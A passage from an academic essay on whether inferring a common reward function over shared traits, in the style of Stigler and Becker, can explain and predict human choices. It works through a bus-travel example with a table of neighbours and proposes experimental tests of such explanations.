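Broome accepts one part of Harsanyi's argument, that people subject to all the same influences will have the same preferences. A single function connecting influences to preferences therefore holds for everyone, and scientists could in principle discover it. That function doesn't reveal whose life is better, but to predict behaviour, Stigler and Becker only need to know how a trait changes people's choices.

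This is the best reply to the charge of relabelling. A common reward that gives each person their own trait fits any behaviour, but one that uses only a few traits, which many people share, can turn out to be wrong. Suppose the only trait that matters is whether someone has friends in town 2. The town is worth 1 more a day than town 1 to people without friends there and 2 more to people with friends, and nobody cares about the ride. Three new neighbours join Ana and Ben:

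| Neighbour | Friends in town 2 | Bus runs | Chance of leaving town 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | no | always | 0.622 |
| Ben | no | half the time | 0.583 |
| Eve | yes | always | 0.731 |
| Finn | yes | half the time | 0.661 |
| Gita | yes | a quarter of the time | 0.599 (predicted) |

The analyst can work out the reward for people without friends from Ana and Ben, and the reward for people with friends from Eve and Finn. The analyst can then use both rewards to predict what Gita will do before anyone has watched her. If each neighbour had a separate trait, Gita would have a new one, and the analyst could not predict what she will do.

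The difference grows with the number of neighbours. A hundred neighbours supply 200 numbers. If the analyst uses one reward for people with friends and another for people without, there are only 6 unknowns besides the constants. That leaves 194 conditions that the data could fail, provided the buses vary enough within each group. If everyone has a separate trait, there are 300 unknowns and no conditions. Rolland and colleagues similarly point out that a reward is easier to identify when the analyst uses fewer features to describe it. They also warn that simple rewards often fail to fit economists' data, so a short list of traits may well fail.

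To test a common reward fairly, the analyst would have to measure the trait separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain, for example by asking people to name their friends in town 2. Inferring friendships from bus trips would bring back the relabelling. The analyst would then fit the reward in some environments and publish predictions for other environments, including for people whose data weren't used in the fitting. Good comparisons would be a reward without traits, a method that extrapolates from past behaviour without inferring a reward, and the same common reward with the traits shuffled at random among the neighbours. If shuffling doesn't make the predictions worse, the traits weren't explaining anything.

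The rival rewards must predict different behavior in the new environment. Suppose the analyst has watched only Ana and Finn. A single reward without traits fits both perfectly. In that reward, a day in town 2 is worth no more than a day in town 1, but people like leaving town 1 and dislike leaving town 2. If the company stopped only the buses out of town 2, this reward and the one based on friendship would both predict that Ana leaves town 1 on 55% of mornings, so the test couldn't distinguish them. If the buses stopped leaving either town, but people could still go to the stop and wait, the reward without traits would predict that Ana sets out from town 1 on 73% of mornings, and the reward based on friendship would predict 50%. About 35 mornings in town 1 would usually be enough to tell these apart.

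A stronger test would change the trait. If friendship explains the difference between Ana and Eve, Ana should leave town 1 as often as Eve once she has made friends in town 2. If instead people make friends in town 2 because they already like it, Ana's behaviour won't change. Introducing randomly chosen residents to people in town 2 would show which explanation is right, although the introductions might also change the residents' beliefs by teaching them about the town.

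Atkin's study of Indian migrants came close to testing Stigler and Becker's kind of explanation. The cooking-skill explanation of the migrants' diets predicted which spouse's migration should reduce a household's calorie intake more, and the prediction was wrong. A mere relabelling would not have made such a prediction.

Passing such tests would not show that the inferred reward is what people want, since a reversed reward with a reversed planner makes the same predictions. It also would not show whether having friends in town 2 makes someone's life better. If making friends takes effort, the amount of effort people are willing to make could show how much they value having friends. But that would be the judgement of people who don't yet have friends there, and people who do might judge differently, as Broome's academic and financial adviser illustrate.
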